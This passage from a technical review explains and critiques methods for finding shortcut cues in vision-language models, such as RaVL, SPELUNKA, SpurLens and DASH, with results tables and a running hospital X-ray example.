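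Suppose a hospital has 100 X-rays with enlarged hearts and 100 with normal hearts, and 20 in each group have a tag. The model correctly classifies 95% of enlarged hearts with the tag and 75% without it. For normal hearts, it correctly classifies 50% with the tag and 90% without it. Both weights are 0.4, so $G_c=0.4\times0.20+0.4\times0.40=0.24$. The model misclassifies ten of the 20 tagged normal hearts. If the tag is the region that looks most like "enlarged heart" in eight of those ten, the tag's influence score is 0.8.

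To test RaVL against known answers, Varma and colleagues fine-tuned VLMs on data with planted correlations, such as a red rectangle that accompanied one kind of clothing. They kept 654 cases in which the shortcut changed accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, both on images with the associated label and on images with some other label. The table gives the percentage of the ten top-ranked regions that contained the planted feature, for increasingly strict versions of this threshold:

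| Method | Over 10 points (654 cases) | Over 20 (369) | Over 30 (234) | Over 40 (168) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaVL | 61.8 | 76.2 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| Method of Yang, Nushi and colleagues | 20.0 | 25.3 | 32.1 | 42.0 |
| Random order | 21.2 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 12.5 |

The paper reports a 191% improvement over the closest baseline, but across all 654 cases that baseline is random order. RaVL was also given the correct boxes around the objects, which an auditor would not have. Without them, a poor division of the image could split a tag across two regions or merge it with a shoulder.

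Attribution improved the results in this evaluation, but comparing accuracy contributed more. The influence score in step 3 works much like an attribution score, since it identifies the region that contributes most to a wrong answer. The ranking in step 4 compares accuracy and needs only the model's answers once the clusters exist. On 171 cases with everyday photographs, the ranking alone reached 40.9%, and adding the influence score raised this to 46.0%. For the strongest shortcuts, it raised the figure from 66.7% to 83.3%.

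Varma and colleagues then applied RaVL to 12 existing VLMs. CLIP recognised fast food restaurants 48.2 percentage points more often when the picture contained a shop sign with text. PubMedCLIP, a medical version, recognised enlarged hearts 15.3 points more often when the X-ray showed metal clips from the patient's clothing.

A hospital would want to know if a model relied on the clips, but a difference in accuracy doesn't confirm that it does. Patients who wore clips may have had larger hearts or a different position in front of the machine. Erasing the clips and comparing the effect with that of a similar edit elsewhere would show whether the model relies on them. The shop sign may not be a spurious cue, because a sign that reads "burgers" is good evidence of a fast food restaurant. The paper also takes nonzero values of $G_c$ as evidence that all 12 models had learned spurious correlations,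 but $G_c$ adds up absolute differences, so random variation alone would make it positive.

### SPELUNKA

RaVL needs correct labels because it starts from errors. When someone uses a VLM to search a photo collection for "a good person", there is no correct answer, so there are no errors to count. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for unexpected associations in searches like this.

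They begin with a set of images of one kind, such as faces. A captioning model describes each image, a language model extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions, and software merges terms with the same meaning. The VLM under audit ranks the images by how well they match a query. For each term $e$, SPELUNKA compares how often it occurs among the $k$ top-ranked images and in the whole set:

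$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top-}k}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e).$$

It repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the images and reports a term if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. In most of the published results, the shift also has to be at least five percentage points.

The model AIMv2 favoured smiling faces for the query "good". For "person", it over-represented Asian women by 18.7 percentage points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling faces by 12.3. An auditor might not have thought to check for any of these biases.

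The captions contain mistakes, and Parent and colleagues argue that these don't change the direction of a result. If the captioner mentions a feature in a share $\alpha$ of the images that have it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, the expected shift is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a true shift of 30 points would appear as 15. But the formula holds only if the captioner has the same error rates on the top-ranked images as on the rest. Suppose the VLM ranks images with large, clear faces higher, and the captioner detects 90% of smiles on those faces but only 60% on others. Smiling would then seem over-represented among the top-ranked images even if it were equally common in both groups.

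The paper's checks vary widely in strength. The most convincing used photographs of televisions from Dollar Street, a collection of household images. The researchers made a random half of them black and white, then searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was black and white, which would happen by chance about once in a million searches. Because the researchers chose those images at random, the lack of colour must have caused the difference. Removing the black-and-white direction from the query's representation brought the share of black-and-white images back to about half. The check also shows that a search for shortcuts can find a cue with no location in the image, provided the captioner mentions it.

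A second check repeated the search for "person" on another collection of faces. Of 15 associations, 14 had the same direction as before, though some were now tiny, such as "shirt", which fell from 6.1 points to 0.4. The agreement in direction makes it less likely that the associations came from one dataset, but any errors the captioner makes on both collections would appear in both sets of results.

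The other results are weaker evidence of reliance. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background predicts the type of bird, SPELUNKA extracted words such as "water" and "forest". This shows that the captions described the backgrounds, but not that the VLM used them. In a comparison with other methods, 16 terms from SPELUNKA predicted which images the VLM would rank in the top 5%, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.93, compared with about 0.68 for a version of RaVL adapted to image search. However, the prediction used the similarity between each image and each term, so 16 ordinary words might also predict the ranking fairly well. A term that predicts the ranking may also be valid rather than spurious, as "ring" is for "jewellery".

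### Comparing images with and without a suspected cue

Large VLMs that answer questions allow a more direct comparison. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) ask GPT-4 for 32 objects or background elements that often appear with a target, such as a road with a fire hydrant. An object detector ranks real photographs by how clearly they show each cue. The researchers then ask the VLM whether the target is present in each of the 50 or 100 photographs at either end of the ranking. SpurLens reports the cue with the largest difference between the two ends.

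Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time when they were in a street, but 83% of the time when they were in unusual places such as a warehouse. Across the objects in COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy was 88.0% when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent.

Picking the largest of many differences exaggerates it. Hosseini and colleagues show by how much in an appendix, where they rank the photographs at random 16 times and keep the largest gap. These are the average gaps in percentage points, with HardImageNet being a smaller set designed to contain strong cues:

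| Model | COCO, SpurLens | COCO, random | HardImageNet, SpurLens | HardImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 9.1 |

On COCO, random rankings produce gaps more than half as large as those SpurLens finds. The cues are still clearly better than chance there, but the reported gaps overstate their effect. For Qwen2-VL on HardImageNet, the SpurLens gap is barely larger than the random one. Choosing the cue on one half of the photographs and measuring its effect on the other half would remove this bias.

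The evidence that cues make VLMs report absent objects is stronger, because one version of the test involved no such selection. It used an existing set of photographs that contain a known cue but not the object. Qwen2-VL reported the object in 9.5% of these and in 1.1% of ordinary photographs. For LLaVA-v1.6, the figures were 12.5% and 2.2%.

Real photographs with and without a cue can differ in other ways. A hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or partly hidden, which would lower accuracy even if the model ignored the road. Generated images give more control. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same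 correct answer. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three VLMs was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue.

A few of the 124 probably passed by chance. If a VLM were right 70% of the time regardless of the cue, ten images of each kind would produce a gap that large about 11% of the time, and at least one of three such VLMs would show it about 30% of the time. Since 64% of the candidates passed, many of the effects must be real. But some of the confirmed errors aren't clearly shortcuts, because one category covers objects that look alike, such as a mannequin and a person.

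An agent can guess what a model relies on and test the guess by itself. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave a language model tools to generate and edit images and query the model under study. Once the agent reaches a conclusion, it tests it on new images generated with and without the proposed attribute. If the model's scores don't differ as predicted, the agent starts another round, up to a limit of ten. Testing on new images avoids much of the selection problem in SpurLens. The agent concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians.

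The researchers checked the agent on 130 models with known dependencies and found that its conclusions improved over successive rounds. Each model is an ordinary object detector with an added rule that lowers the score when, for example, a bird isn't on a beach. Shortcuts that a network has learned may be less clear-cut. *RoentMod* (2025) applies the same idea to chest X-rays by editing real images, and its results suggest that some diagnostic models use one finding as a shortcut to another.

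### Many cases against one heatmap

A person reading heatmaps one at a time has to notice the same odd highlight on several images, remember it, and work out which property of the region matters. The searches make this easier by pooling hundreds or thousands of cases, so a weak but consistent effect can stand out. Most of them also produce a named feature, such as "smiling" or "crosswalk", which an auditor can add or remove. SpRAy and RaVL instead produce a group of similar examples, and a person has to name the feature they share.

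An association confirmed by pooling describes the model's average behaviour, but a doctor may want to know whether the clips influenced the answer for one patient. A heatmap is at least specific to that answer, though the doctor would still need to edit the X-ray to check the heatmap.

Most of these searches also use no heatmaps. They show that an auditor can often find shortcuts by comparing a model's outputs across well-chosen images, but they aren't evidence that attribution scores are faithful.

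### Shortcuts outside the search

The list of candidates limits what most searches can find. *DASH* shows how much a language model's suggestions can leave out. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched a web-scale image collection for photographs in which VLMs report an absent object. One version begins with 50 descriptions written by a language model. The other starts from the same descriptions but adjusts a generated image to minimise

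$$-\log P_{\text{VLM}}(\text{"yes"})-\log\big(1-P_{\text{detector}}(\text{object})\big),$$

so that the VLM reports the object while a separate detector does not. Both versions then look for real photographs that resemble their starting points and keep those that fool the VLM.

For PaliGemma, a small VLM, the written descriptions led to 1,892 clusters of misleading photographs and the adjusted images to 3,895. The clusters from the descriptions showed mostly obvious associations, such as mountainsides with ptarmigans, which live there. The adjusted images also led to photographs of beads in which PaliGemma reported a leopard. Augustin and colleagues suggest that beads with a leopard pattern may be the reason, but the cluster doesn't show which property of the beads matters.

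*DASH* covers only false reports of an object, and *SpuriVerse* also starts from errors, so both would miss a shortcut that has so far always led to the right answer. RaVL can't find the tag either if every X-ray in the hospital's collection has it, because there are no untagged images for comparison and the weight $w_y$ is zero.

These methods can also miss diffuse cues, which aren't confined to one part of the image. SpurLens discards candidates such as "sunlight" because its detector can't put a box around them, and RaVL looks for clusters of regions. SPELUNKA found the grey televisions, but a captioner is unlikely to describe a chest X-ray as slightly blurred. An auditor who knows about the portable machine could add "blurred" to the list by hand and measure sharpness directly.

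These searches also largely leave out cues in the text. SpurLens averages over three wordings of each question to reduce the influence of wording. If a question's wording makes the model answer "yes" for every image, accuracy is the same with and without any visual cue, so the gap is zero and the model appears sound. Removing the image can show that the wording alone is enough to produce the answer, but not which words are responsible. A hospital could adapt these searches by collecting phrases from doctors' requests and adding or removing each one while keeping the X-ray the same. It could then retest the phrases with the largest effects, using cases from new patients.
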